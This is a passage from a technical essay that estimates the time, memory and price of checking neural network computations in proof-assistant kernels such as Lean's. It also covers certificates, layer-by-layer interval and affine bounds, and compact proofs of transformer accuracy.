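The figures for native compilation may be optimistic because they assume that hardware floats are a hundred times faster than emulated ones, which Bertholon and colleagues found possible in benchmarks. *Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux, 2023) reports a speedup of at least a factor of ten from using hardware floats in two existing proof libraries. If a network gained only a factor of ten, the forward pass would take 4.8 hours with native compilation instead of 29 minutes.

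### Memory for weights and for intermediate terms

The table below gives the memory that the weights alone need in Lean's kernel. Its three columns are for weights stored as packed rows with digits wide enough for dot products, as lists that share equal values (at the official kernel's average for mathlib), and as rationals in ordinary notation.

| Model | Weights touched | 3.4 bytes each | 88 bytes each | 432 bytes each |
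|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 101,770 | 0.3 MB | 9 MB | 44 MB |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.4 GB | 11 GB | 54 GB |
| Dense 8-billion model | 8 billion | 27 GB | 0.7 TB | 3.5 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 0.18 TB | 4.6 TB | 22 TB |

But the kernel also stores intermediate terms, which are the larger problem. The Lean Kernel Arena lists time and peak memory for each test. Subtracting the 32 ms and 92 MB that a trivial file uses, then dividing memory by time, gives the memory added per second of calculation. Four tests have "magma-list" in their names. A magma is a set with a binary operation, so these tests probably look up products in tables stored as lists.

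| Test | Time | Memory | Added per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| magma-list-pair-n7 | 1.71 s | 0.45 GB | 0.22 GB |
| magma-list-deep-n21 | 2.70 s | 0.69 GB | 0.22 GB |
| magma-list-pair-n21 | 18.6 s | 4.0 GB | 0.21 GB |
| magma-list-deep-n36 | 35.5 s | 7.8 GB | 0.22 GB |
| gf3-matrix-product | 1.82 s | 3.5 GB | 1.9 GB |

In the magma tests, memory grows in proportion to running time over a twentyfold range. At 0.21 to 1.9 GB per second, a 20-day calculation in a single declaration would need between 360 TB and 3.3 PB of memory, which no single machine has. Even GPT-2 small would need 0.9 to 8 TB. Some calculations use much less memory. For example, the test grind-field-kernel-cancel runs for 25.8 s and adds only 11 MB per second, which would come to 19 TB over 20 days. However, that test simplifies algebraic expressions, which is less like computing a network layer than the matrix product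 is.

The calculation therefore has to be split into many declarations so that the kernel can discard intermediate terms after each one. An untrusted program first runs the model and records every activation. Each declaration then proves that a few rows of one weight matrix, applied to the recorded inputs, give the recorded outputs, and a final theorem joins these results. (The next section, "Certificates and layer-by-layer bound checks", applies the same idea to bounds.) A declaration with 150,000 multiply-adds takes the kernel about 5 seconds and 1 to 10 GB of memory. At that size, Mistral Large 4 would need about 347,000 declarations for one token.

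### Price

Cloud prices vary with the region, the contract and the age of the hardware, so the estimate assumes round rates of $0.10 an hour for a processor core with 16 GB of memory, and $10 an hour per terabyte of memory on machines with several terabytes. The results scale in proportion to these rates.

How much the 20 days cost depends on whether the checking process has to hold all the weights at once:

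```
all weights in one machine:   4.6 TB × $10 × 481 h ≈ $22,000
one declaration at a time:    1 core × $0.10 × 481 h ≈ $48
```

Memory accounts for nearly all of the larger bill. The machine holds 4.6 TB of terms in memory for 20 days while one core works through them, using only a tiny part at any moment. If each declaration is a separate file with its 150,000 weights and the recorded inputs, the weights take up about 13 MB, an ordinary core is enough, and the price depends on the processor. A script can also generate each file just before the check and delete it afterwards, which avoids storing several terabytes of exported terms.

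Checked in this way, the four models cost:

| Model | 8,000 multiply-adds per second | 30,000 per second | 150,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | under 1 cent | under 1 cent | under 1 cent |
| GPT-2 small | $0.43 | $0.11 | $0.02 |
| Dense 8-billion model | $28 | $7 | $1.50 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $180 | $48 | $10 |

These prices cover only machine time. Someone also has to define the architecture in Lean, write the program that generates the pieces and prove the theorem that joins them. That could easily take months of skilled work and cost far more than any amount in the table, but each architecture would need it only once.

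### A prompt of 1,000 tokens

A claim about the model's response to a prompt has to cover every token in the prompt. For 1,000 tokens, Mistral Large 4 needs about 52 trillion multiply-adds. Attention adds roughly 1 per cent for a hypothetical model with 60 blocks and a combined head width of 8,192. At the middle speed, checking the 1,000-token pass would take 55 years on one core and cost $48,000, with a cost range of $10,000 to $180,000. The dense 8-billion-parameter model would take 8.5 years and cost about $7,400.

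The number of weights touched grows much more slowly. Mistral Large 4 sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts, and its published sizes show roughly how the parameters divide between the experts and the rest:

```
always used + all routed experts    = 1,050 billion
always used + 4/128 of the experts  =    52 billion

routed experts = 998 / (1 − 4/128)  ≈ 1,030 billion
always used                         ≈    20 billion
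```

If the router chose experts at random, a given expert would remain unused after n tokens with probability (1 − 4/128)ⁿ. This gives the following totals:

| Tokens | Weights touched | At 3.4 bytes | At 88 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 billion | 0.18 TB | 4.6 TB |
| 10 | 300 billion | 1.0 TB | 26 TB |
| 100 | 1,007 billion | 3.4 TB | 89 TB |
| 1,000 | 1,050 billion | 3.6 TB | 92 TB |

Real routers don't choose at random, and a prompt on a single subject may leave some experts unused for longer, but a prompt of ordinary length still uses nearly all of the model. The work grows 1,000-fold and the weights only 20-fold, so anything the kernel does once per weight, such as reading it from a file, is a smaller share of the total. Keeping all the weights in one machine is even less attractive, because holding 92 TB would cost $920 an hour and a single core would still need 55 years.

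### Does the cost stay proportional to the work?

A linear estimate is less reliable the further it extrapolates beyond its largest measurement. The line classifier in Isabelle uses 112 multiply-adds, 8.7 orders of magnitude fewer than Mistral Large 4 uses for one token. The arena's matrix product takes between 14,000 and 275,000 multiply-adds if its matrices have 24 to 65 rows, which reduces the gap to 5 to 7 orders of magnitude.

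Splitting the calculation removes most of this gap. A declaration with 150,000 multiply-adds is about the size of the matrix product, so the estimate now depends on repeating a calculation of known size 347,000 times rather than on how the kernel behaves in a calculation a million times longer. The estimate could still be wrong if one piece takes longer than expected or if the kernel slows down as pieces accumulate.

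Checking seems to slow down modestly as material accumulates in one process. Times and file sizes in the Lean Kernel Arena work out to 0.20 s per megabyte for the official kernel on the 332 MB test init and 0.34 s per megabyte on mathlib, which is 18 times as large. Nano-lean takes 11 to 12 ms per megabyte on both, so the difference probably isn't due to harder proofs in mathlib. Checking each piece in a fresh process would avoid the slowdown but add 32 ms per start.

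The time for a single piece is easier to get wrong, and one risk is substitution. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/beta-ladder"* nests 2,000 functions and applies each to one argument. Any checker needs 2,000 beta steps for this, but one that copies the rest of the body at every step copies about 2 million levels in total, so its running time grows with the square of the depth. A checker that keeps a separate list of variables and their values needs only linear time. The official kernel takes 1.67 s, or about 0.8 ms per step, compared with about a microsecond in the church-numerals test. If a formalisation gave each of GPT-2 small's 217,000 intermediate values its own nested variable, the same quadratic growth would make the substitutions take about five hours, compared with 69 minutes for all the arithmetic. A loop over a list avoids this because its body stays small.

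Another risk is array access. In a September 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Robin Arnez pointed out that Lean reads an array entry in constant time in compiled code, but in the kernel the time grows with the length of the array. Reading all 4,096 weights of a row by position means passing 8.4 million entries. At the speed Breitner measured for lists, this would take about eight minutes, compared with 0.14 s for the dot product itself. Code that loops over an array by index, as an efficient compiled program would, would therefore be thousands of times slower than the estimate.

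Cached terms take up a lot of memory, but switching off the caches could make the calculation far slower. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/repeated-subproblem"* compares two binary trees in which both branches of every node are the same. A checker that records which pairs it has already found equal needs about 20 comparisons for a tree of depth 20, and one that doesn't may need a million. The official kernel finishes the test in barely more than its start-up time, whereas metalean-slow takes 149 times as long. Networks share values in a similar way, since every hidden value feeds many outputs, so it is safer to keep the caches and split the calculation into smaller pieces.

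Kernel reduction may also build larger terms than a calculation needs. In an October 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive about a large reduction, Mario Carneiro guessed that the kernel does not evaluate strictly on demand and so, at some point, produces a term 300,000 times the size of an already large one.

Deep recursion can make a checker fail outright. *Do better than `grind`/`grobner`* (Wang, 2026) describes an attempt to prove that one polynomial is a combination of others. The algebra program Sage found the coefficients, but they were several hundred kilobytes long, and checking them overflowed the stack, the memory that tracks nested calls. A dot product should not need that much depth. The longest one in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 terms, slightly below the reduction depth of 14,520 that the official kernel handles in the church-numerals test. Longer rows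 can be split into parts.

The kernel also has to read the weights. James Hanson notes in the discussion thread about the Lean Kernel Arena that a one-line theorem about addition becomes 572 lines when exported, mostly because the file includes the definitions it depends on. For a piece with 150,000 weights, such an overhead is negligible. The weights themselves take at least one line each. Several of the arena's tests with files of 250 to 600 KB involve little calculation, and their times suggest that the official kernel reads about 11 MB per second:

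```
52 billion lines × 53 bytes  ≈ 2.8 TB
2.8 TB / 11 MB per second    ≈ 2.9 days
```

This adds 14 per cent to the middle estimate of 20 days, but more than 70 per cent to the fast estimate of 4 days. Packed rows would cut the number of lines several hundredfold.

Garbage collection is mainly a concern in Rocq. Lean frees a term as soon as nothing refers to it, which spreads the work evenly over the calculation. Rocq is written in OCaml, whose garbage collector repeatedly walks through the objects still in use, and a process with a terabyte of linked terms would spend a growing share of its time on this. Splitting the calculation into small pieces also solves this problem.

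### Parallel checking and faster checkers

Once the untrusted program has recorded all the activations, the kernel can check the layers in any order or in parallel. A normal forward pass has to run them in sequence, because each layer needs the previous layer's output. Checking the 347,000 pieces of one Mistral Large 4 token would take 20 days on one core and 29 minutes on 1,000 cores, and would cost $48 either way. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would take 20 days on the 1,000 cores.

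Joining the results adds time. If the final theorem needs 100 to 1,000 exported lines per piece to match that piece's outputs with the inputs of later pieces, the official kernel would check it in 10 minutes to 1.8 hours, at its speed on mathlib. Beyond about 1,000 cores, this step would take most of the time unless the proof joined the pieces layer by layer, which several machines could also do in parallel. The process that checks the final theorem has to accept the other results without rechecking them, so anyone relying on the theorem must also trust that the records of what each machine checked are accurate and that all the machines used the same definitions.

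Faster checkers could reduce the time by more than the factor of 2.4 that kefir gains on the matrix product. In the Lean Kernel Arena, kefir is nearly 8 times as fast as the official kernel on two of the magma-list tests and 87 times as fast on magma-list-deep-n36. A speedup of 8 times would reduce the 20 days to two and a half. At Mathgraph's 11 million beta steps per second, the time would be between 13 hours and 5.5 days, if other steps were as fast and each multiply-add took 10 to 100 steps.

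In the 2023 thread, Carneiro wrote that he and Lean's chief developer, Leonardo de Moura, were looking into kernel reduction and saw "a lot of low hanging fruits". He asked for examples of proofs with long reductions, because Lean's test suite had few. The arena now provides such tests, but the official kernel is not yet faster at matrix products. Its development version of 14 November 2026 checks mathlib 19 per cent faster than the current release but takes 29 per cent longer on the matrix product.

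### Sensitivity

Each row of the table changes one assumption of the base case for Mistral Large 4.

| Assumption | Core time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20 days | $48 |
| Slow formalisation (8,000 multiply-adds per second) | 75 days | $180 |
| Fast formalisation (150,000 per second) | 4.0 days | $10 |
| Fastest Lean checker on the matrix product | 7.5 days | $18 |
| Two bounds for every value | 40 days | $96 |
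| One exported line per weight | 23 days | $55 |
| Processor waits for memory two thirds of the time | 60 days | $144 |
| Packed rows, 1 ms for each dot product of 768 terms | 19 hours | $2 |
| Rocq bytecode with hardware floats | 4.8 hours | $0.50 |
| Separate proof for each operation | 24 years | $21,000 |
| All weights in one machine | 20 days | $22,000 |
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 55 years | $48,000 |

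The table includes a row for memory waits because the arena's virtual CPU time leaves them out. The factor of three is a guess. The packed-rows entry is the most interesting because packing keeps the official kernel and adds nothing to the trusted computing base, but it is only a plausible calculation until someone runs a benchmark.

With a slow formalisation, two bounds per value and delays waiting for memory, the check takes 450 days of core time and costs about $1,100. With a fast formalisation of the integer network, it takes 4 days and costs $10. A reasonable range for one token, using ordinary reduction in the official kernel, is therefore $10 to $1,000, most likely $50 to $100. The range for a prompt of 1,000 tokens is $10,000 to $1 million.

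### Other estimates

The closest published figure seems to be Gross and colleagues' extrapolation of 10¹² to 10¹³ lines of proof. Even if each line became a single line in an export file, the official kernel would need between 210 days and 5.8 years to check them, and a line of written proof usually becomes many exported lines. Their estimate is higher because it gives every parameter its own lines of proof. It is a reasonable warning about proofs of that kind, and the 24-year figure for proving each operation separately supports it.

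Developers of proof tools tend to assume that large calculations belong outside the kernel. TorchLean can run networks on graphics processors, but George and colleagues treat that code as an external interface and don't claim to have verified it. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion about arrays, a participant hoped that fast tensor operations, backed by slower verified alternatives, could make Lean a language for neural networks. Arnez replied that `native_decide` and the kernel already offer this choice. At the middle speeds, one token of Mistral Large 4 would take 3.6 hours with `native_decide` and 20 days in the kernel. That difference is a good reason to keep everyday work out of the kernel, but checking a single token there once is still feasible.

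### What the price buys

The $48 buys a proof that, for this token and these keys and values, the integer network with these weights gives these scores. The proof doesn't cover a prompt that differs by one word, or what a data centre's floating-point program returns for the same prompt. Anyone can get the same scores, without a proof, by running the model on graphics processors for a fraction of a second.

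Checking an error-rate claim multiplies the price by the number of test cases. With 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, the check would take about 550,000 core-years and cost $480 million. Sampling lowers this price but changes the claim, as the section on random checks and sampling explains.

For a region claim, propagating interval bounds through Mistral Large 4 takes two to four times as many multiply-adds as one forward pass, so the kernel could do it for only $100 to $200 per token. But the resulting bounds may be too wide to prove anything. On the MNIST network in TorchLean, which is tiny by comparison, interval bounds proved none of the 30 claims.

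## Certificates and layer-by-layer bound checks

A certificate is data from an untrusted program that lets a simpler checker confirm a result without repeating the search for it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes trial and error, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. A forward pass involves no search, so a certificate can't shorten the check in this way.

### Why one forward pass has no short certificate

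The neuron max(0, 2x − 3y + 1) from the first section gives 4 for the input (3, 1). Suppose a checker accepts this claim with a certificate, and never reads the weight −3. If someone changes the weight to −2, the output becomes 5. The checker reads the same data as before, including the old certificate, so it still accepts the claim that the output is 4. It is therefore unsound, because it accepts a false claim.

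By the same argument, any deterministic checker must read every weight that can change the result on the given input. Checking one token of Mistral Large 4 therefore takes at least 52 billion reads. An ordinary forward pass performs one multiply-add with each weight it reads, so even a perfect certificate could save at most the difference between a multiply-add and a read for each weight. In a kernel, part of the work for each multiply-add is opening the list of weights, and a certificate can't save that part because a read also requires it.

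A long prompt leaves more room for a check to save work. A prompt of 1,000 tokens uses 1.05 trillion weights but needs 52 trillion multiply-adds, about 50 per weight. Random checks, covered in the next section, can exploit this gap, and the argument above does not apply to them.

A deterministic checker can also skip some weights. A weight has no effect if its input is zero, so if 600 of the 784 pixels in an image are black, the checker can skip 76,800 of the digit classifier's 101,632 weights. For the same reason, it can skip the unused experts in a mixture-of-experts model once the proof has established the router's choice. If the claim has some slack, the checker can also skip weights whose combined effect fits within that slack. An 8-bit integer weight lies between −128 and 127, so if its input is 0.001, it changes a sum by at most 0.128.

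A check can also skip weights if someone has already proved a summary of them. Suppose a lemma states that the absolute values of the weights in a row add up to at most 3, and that the bias is −10. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, the sum is at most −7 and the ReLU returns zero, so later checks never need to read that row. Proving the lemma requires reading each weight once, but the lemma then applies to any number of inputs. Similarly, every prompt that begins with the same fixed text can reuse that text's keys and values.

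Proving that a matrix has a simpler structure can also reduce the work. Applying a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to one token's vector takes 16.8 million multiply-adds. If the matrix is the product of a 4,096 by 64 matrix and a 64 by 4,096 matrix, applying the two factors in turn takes only 524,288. Multiplying out the factors to prove this takes 1.07 billion multiply-adds, so the proof reduces the total work once the matrix is applied to at least 67 tokens. Trained matrices rarely factor exactly, however, so the proof usually has to bound the remaining error too.

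### Claims that require a search

Certificates are more useful for region claims, because proving such a claim often requires a search. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the usual method, branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for every neuron. If these are too loose to settle the claim, it picks a ReLU and treats positive and negative inputs as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, which tightens the bounds. The verifier repeats the procedure within each case, so the number of cases can grow exponentially. According to *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026), the top two tools at VNN-COMP 2025, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both use forms of branch and bound.

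If the verifier finds an input that violates the claim, that input is a certificate, and checking it takes one forward pass. If no such input exists, the certificate has to rule out a violation at every input the claim covers. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that such certificates are probably not always short. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so short certificates for all true region claims would mean that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

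The same paper introduced certificates for Marabou, a verifier that combines case splits with linear programming. Each certificate is a tree of cases, with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. LeanCert's example network is small enough to show how these multipliers work. Its output is ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(x + y), with x and y between 0.4 and 0.6. The true maximum is 1.2, but interval bounds give 1.4 and affine bounds give 1.3, so neither can prove that the output stays below 1.25.

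To prove this with a certificate, assume that some input gives an output o of at least 1.25. The sum x + y is always positive here, so its ReLU changes nothing. Write b for x − y, f for ReLU(b), and a for the difference f − b. Every input then satisfies three equations:

```
R1:   x − y − b     = 0
R2:   f + x + y − o = 0
R3:   f − b − a     = 0
```

The certificate splits on the sign of b. If b is at least 0, then f = b and a = 0, and the multipliers are 1, 1 and −1:

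```
R1 + R2 − R3  = 2x − o + a
largest value = 2·0.6 − 1.25 + 0 = −0.05
```

The combination must equal zero because each equation does, but its largest possible value is negative. No counterexample exists in this case. If b is at most 0, then f = 0, and R2 is enough by itself:

```
R2            = f + x + y − o
largest value = 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.25 = −0.05
```

When linear equations with bounds on their variables have no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that there are multipliers that prove it. The verifier may have to rewrite the equations many times to find these multipliers. The checker only multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and uses one end of each variable's range to confirm that the sum cannot hold.

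Each weight appears in one equation, so checking one case takes up to about one multiply-add per weight, as many as a forward pass. A certificate with 10,000 cases can therefore take as much work to check as 10,000 forward passes. Checking takes less work if many multipliers are zero, and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that d + 1 nonzero multipliers are always enough, where d is the dimension of the system.

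### A verified checker in Imandra

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), wrote a checker for Marabou's certificates and proved it sound, meaning that if it accepts a certificate, no counterexample exists. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they ran is the one they proved correct. The proof shows that valid multipliers rule out a single case and that the two sides of every split together cover all possibilities.

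They tested the checker on two sets of claims and included only certificates smaller than 5 MB. The times are averages per claim.

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Unverified checker in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified checker in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The verified checker took about 8,200 times as long as the C++ program on the first set and 890 times as long on the second. It took more than four times as long as Marabou's search, so the certificates saved no time in this experiment. Their benefit was that a sound checker with exact arithmetic confirmed the results of a complex floating-point program.

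Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the exact arithmetic and to their use of lists, which are easy to reason about but inefficient when most entries are zero. The robot controller, for example, has nine inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and three outputs, which gives 67 equations in 108 variables. Only 579 of the 7,236 entries in the coefficient table are nonzero, so a checker that goes through the whole table does about 12 times as much work as necessary.

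That is too little to explain a factor of 890, let alone 8,200. The two averages are also suspiciously close, given that the C++ checker took ten times longer on the second set. Desmartin and colleagues suggest that Imandra's time may be proportional to Marabou's, but say this needs further investigation. A large fixed overhead per certificate, such as reading the file, would also fit the figures.

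An earlier version of the checker had a much smaller slowdown. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) translated it from Imandra into OCaml, compiled it, and found it about 150 times slower than the C++ program on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Its soundness proof was not yet complete.

### Certificates for larger networks

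Certificate size becomes a problem on larger networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Marabou also records every tighter limit it derives during the search, along with its multipliers, even if the final proof doesn't use it.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes the unused limits. The program works backwards from each contradiction to find the limits the contradiction relies on. It then looks for contradictions that would still hold without some of those limits. In the example above, the largest value was −0.05, so the program could also remove a limit that contributes only 0.01 to this margin.

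The table shows the effect on two sets of networks, the aircraft collision avoidance benchmark ACAS-Xu and CORA, whose network classifies handwritten digits. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes. The last column estimates how long Lean's official kernel would take to check the reduced certificate, at 30,000 multiply-adds per second and one multiply-add per weight for each list of multipliers.

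| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Weights | Lists of multipliers | C++ checking time | Lean kernel, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS-Xu | 300 | 13,000 | 302,021, reduced to 52,890 | 66 s, reduced to 7.8 s | 6.4 hours |
| CORA | 1,750 | 573,500 | 49,202, reduced to 8,820 | 1,633 s, reduced to 266 s | 47 hours |

By comparison, the kernel could evaluate the ACAS-Xu network on one input in less than half a second. The estimates are probably too high, because many multipliers are zero, but they show how much longer the kernel can take to check a claim about a region of inputs when it needs thousands of case splits.

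Before the reduction, Marabou ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS-Xu claims. After Isac and colleagues removed the unused bounds, it ran out of memory on none of them, although 29 ran out of time instead. Isac and colleagues included every VNN-COMP benchmark to which this version of Marabou reasonably scales, so 1,750 neurons was close to its practical limit.

A language model is far beyond that limit. GPT-2 small applies the curved function in its feed-forward layers 36,864 times per token, and a single split does not make a curve linear. A region claim about one token of Mistral Large 4 would almost certainly need many more lists of multipliers than the CORA network, but checking even the same number would take about 480 core-years and cost $420,000.

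PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a newer version of the Marabou approach, makes certificates easier to check independently. It combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format. An existing program, Carcara, can check these proofs with exact arithmetic, and Isabelle can rebuild them as proofs that its own kernel checks. More than 99 per cent of the proofs passed Carcara's checks. PICID gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps could have caused the error. The certificates don't cover PICID's preprocessing, which simplifies the network before the search, so a complete proof would have to justify that step separately.

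### Layer lemmas

A proof can also avoid case splits and carry limits through the network one layer at a time. The simplest version represents each value by a centre c and a radius r, meaning that the true value lies between c − r and c + r. For a linear layer, write each input as xⱼ = cⱼ + eⱼ, where eⱼ is between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output i is then

bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ cⱼ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ eⱼ.

The first two terms are the new centre. The last term lies furthest from zero when every eⱼ has size rⱼ and all the products have the same sign, so the new radius is

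Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ.

Computing an interval's centre takes one multiply-add per weight and computing its radius takes another, so interval bounds require twice as many multiply-adds as a forward pass. To apply a ReLU, the checker computes the interval's two endpoints, replaces negative ones with zero, and converts the result back to a centre and radius.

A layer lemma states that inputs of a layer within one set of limits give outputs within another. Two such lemmas combine without any further arithmetic. In Lean, with `f1` and `f2` for the layers and `B0`, `B1` and `B2` for the limits:

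```
theorem layer1 : ∀ x ∈ B0, f1 x ∈ B1
theorem layer2 : ∀ h ∈ B1, f2 h ∈ B2

theorem both : ∀ x ∈ B0, f2 (f1 x) ∈ B2 :=
  fun x hx => layer2 (f1 x) (layer1 x hx)
```

The proofs of `layer1` and `layer2` contain all the calculation. An untrusted program can choose `B1` in advance, and two machines can then check the two lemmas in parallel. The proof still works if the first layer's calculation gives tighter bounds than `B1`, so the program can round `B1` outwards to short numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* combines its certificates in a similar way, with one for each propagation step.

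For a model with 8 billion weights in 32 equal layers, at 100 bytes per weight, checking one layer at a time reduces the peak memory for weights from 800 GB to 25 GB. The total work stays at 16 billion multiply-adds, or about 6.2 days on one core. With one core for each layer, the check would take 4.6 hours and still cost about $15.

The 25 GB do not include intermediate terms. If these accumulate at the 0.21 to 1.9 GB per second measured for the official kernel, a single declaration for a whole layer would need 3.5 to 32 TB. The proof therefore has to split each layer into groups of rows, as in the estimate for a single token, and join the groups into a layer lemma.

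### How the limits widen

Interval bounds do not track shared inputs, so they widen from layer to layer. Suppose x is 3 ± 0.1 and y is 1 ± 0.1. The first layer computes their sum and difference, and the second recovers x and y:

```
h₁ = x + y            4 ± 0.2
h₂ = x − y            2 ± 0.2
(h₁ + h₂)/2           3 ± 0.2     true range: 3 ± 0.1
(h₁ − h₂)/2           1 ± 0.2     true range: 1 ± 0.1
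```

The network returns its inputs unchanged, but the radius has doubled. In a stack of 32 such linear layers, the radius would double 16 times, from 0.1 to about 6,554. Trained networks are less regular, but they also combine values that depend on the same inputs in almost every layer.

Attention adds another source of error because it multiplies two uncertain values. The product of c₁ ± r₁ and c₂ ± r₂ has centre c₁c₂ and radius |c₁|r₂ + |c₂|r₁ + r₁r₂, so (3 ± 0.1)(2 ± 0.1) becomes 6 ± 0.51. The softmax then exponentiates the scores, so if every score can move by r in either direction, a token's share of the attention can change by a factor of up to e²ʳ. A radius of 0.51 allows a factor of 2.8, and a radius of 5 allows a factor of 22,000. With bounds that wide, the proof can't establish which tokens the head attends to, and the bounds on the head's output cover nearly everything it could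 produce. Interval bounds for a transformer are therefore useful only if the radius of the scores stays within a few units in every block.

### The cost of affine bounds

Affine bounds avoid much of this widening. For each neuron, the checker keeps a lower and an upper bound, each a linear expression in the inputs. In the example, (h₁ + h₂)/2 becomes ((x + y) + (x − y))/2 = x, and the radius stays at 0.1. Errors arise only at the nonlinear functions, which the checker must enclose between straight lines.

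If d inputs can vary, each expression has d coefficients and a constant. Carrying both expressions through a linear layer takes 2(d + 1) multiply-adds per weight, so the amount of computation depends on how many inputs the region allows to vary. The table applies this count to the dense 8-billion-parameter model in Lean's official kernel at the middle speed, leaving out the nonlinear functions and attention products.

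| Bounds | Multiply-adds per weight | Core time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2 | 6.2 days | $15 |
| Affine, one quantity varies | 4 | 12 days | $30 |
| Affine, all 4,096 numbers of one token's embedding vary | 8,194 | 69 years | $61,000 |

Checking a claim about a single parameter, such as the strength of one fixed change to the embedding, takes little computation with affine bounds. If the claim covers every small change to the embedding, affine bounds take about 4,000 times as much computation as intervals.

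The checker can also work backwards from the final claim, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. This takes about one multiply-add per weight for each claim, however many inputs vary. But the checker needs limits on the input of every nonlinear function to construct the lines. It can take these limits from interval bounds, which require less computation but make the lines looser, or compute each limit with its own backward pass. For a 784-256-256-10 network, full backward passes for all neurons take about 200 times as many multiply-adds as interval bounds.

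TorchLean's affine run on MNIST took only 3.7 times as long as its interval run, which suggests that it used a variant that needs less computation. This would also fit the loose middle-layer bounds that George and colleagues reported.

Certificates can help here because an untrusted program can find which neurons need tight limits and which lines work best, so the checker does backward passes only for those neurons. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses such certificates. Its checker confirms that the multipliers are not negative, that the weighted constraints add up to the claimed expression, and that the resulting limit is at least as strong as claimed. But in a large transformer, thousands of values per token may need tight limits, and each one can take as much computation as a forward pass.

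### Compact proofs

Farkas certificates and layer lemmas prove claims about one region at a time, but a proof of an error rate has to cover a whole distribution of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened such proofs by first studying the trained model's weights to find the algorithm they implement, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

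"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no feed-forward layers, no normalisation and 8,320 parameters. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are equally likely. On average, the models answer 99.92 per cent of them correctly.

Testing all the inputs gives the exact accuracy. The shorter proofs give a guaranteed lower bound on it, which may be far below the true value. The table lists some of the strategies, with the bounds averaged over the models. The last column converts the operation counts into time in Lean's official kernel, counting two operations as one multiply-add.

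| Proof | Floating-point operations | Proved accuracy | Lean kernel, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 74 years |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 9 minutes |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 35 s |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 70 s |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 35 s |

The first row probably overstates the cost of testing every input. A direct count gives about 12,500 multiply-adds per input, which would take 81 days in the kernel for all inputs. Even so, the cubic proof is more than 10,000 times shorter and gives up less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. Gross and colleagues proved on paper that each calculation gives a valid lower bound. They ran the calculations as ordinary programs, so no kernel has checked these results.

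The cubic proof is so named because its number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64. It relies on attention averaging the tokens' contributions. If the model answers correctly whenever the smaller numbers competing with the maximum are all equal, it also answers correctly when they are mixed. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of the largest number, the last number and one competitor. There are about 87,000 of these, each with a few arrangements.

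The shorter proofs use more of the model's algorithm. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, almost regardless of which number comes last, and then copies what it attends to. The 64 by 64 table of attention scores is therefore close to a single row repeated 64 times. This makes it nearly rank one, with a largest component about 620 times the size of the next. A proof can work with that component and assume that the rest has the worst possible effect on the answer. This saves time, but the assumed effect is much worse than the actual one, so the proved accuracy drops.

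Part of the loss arises, as in interval bounds, because one quantity can take different values in different parts of the calculation. Suppose y is 0 or 10, z is −1 or 1, and the proof needs a lower bound on the sum of y and (z − y). Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 + (−11) = −11, which requires y to be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues first average the second part over z, which gives −y, then subtract this average from the second part and add it to the first. The parts become z and 0 respectively, so the separate minima add up to −1, which is the exact minimum of the sum. Without this step, the accuracy established by the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent.

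All of these proofs must read every weight. Even the shortest takes about a million multiply-adds for a model with 8,320 parameters. The proofs reduce computation by covering many inputs with one calculation, which ordinary testing cannot do. Better explanations also give better bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the proved accuracy tends to be higher for models whose attention table is closer to rank one.

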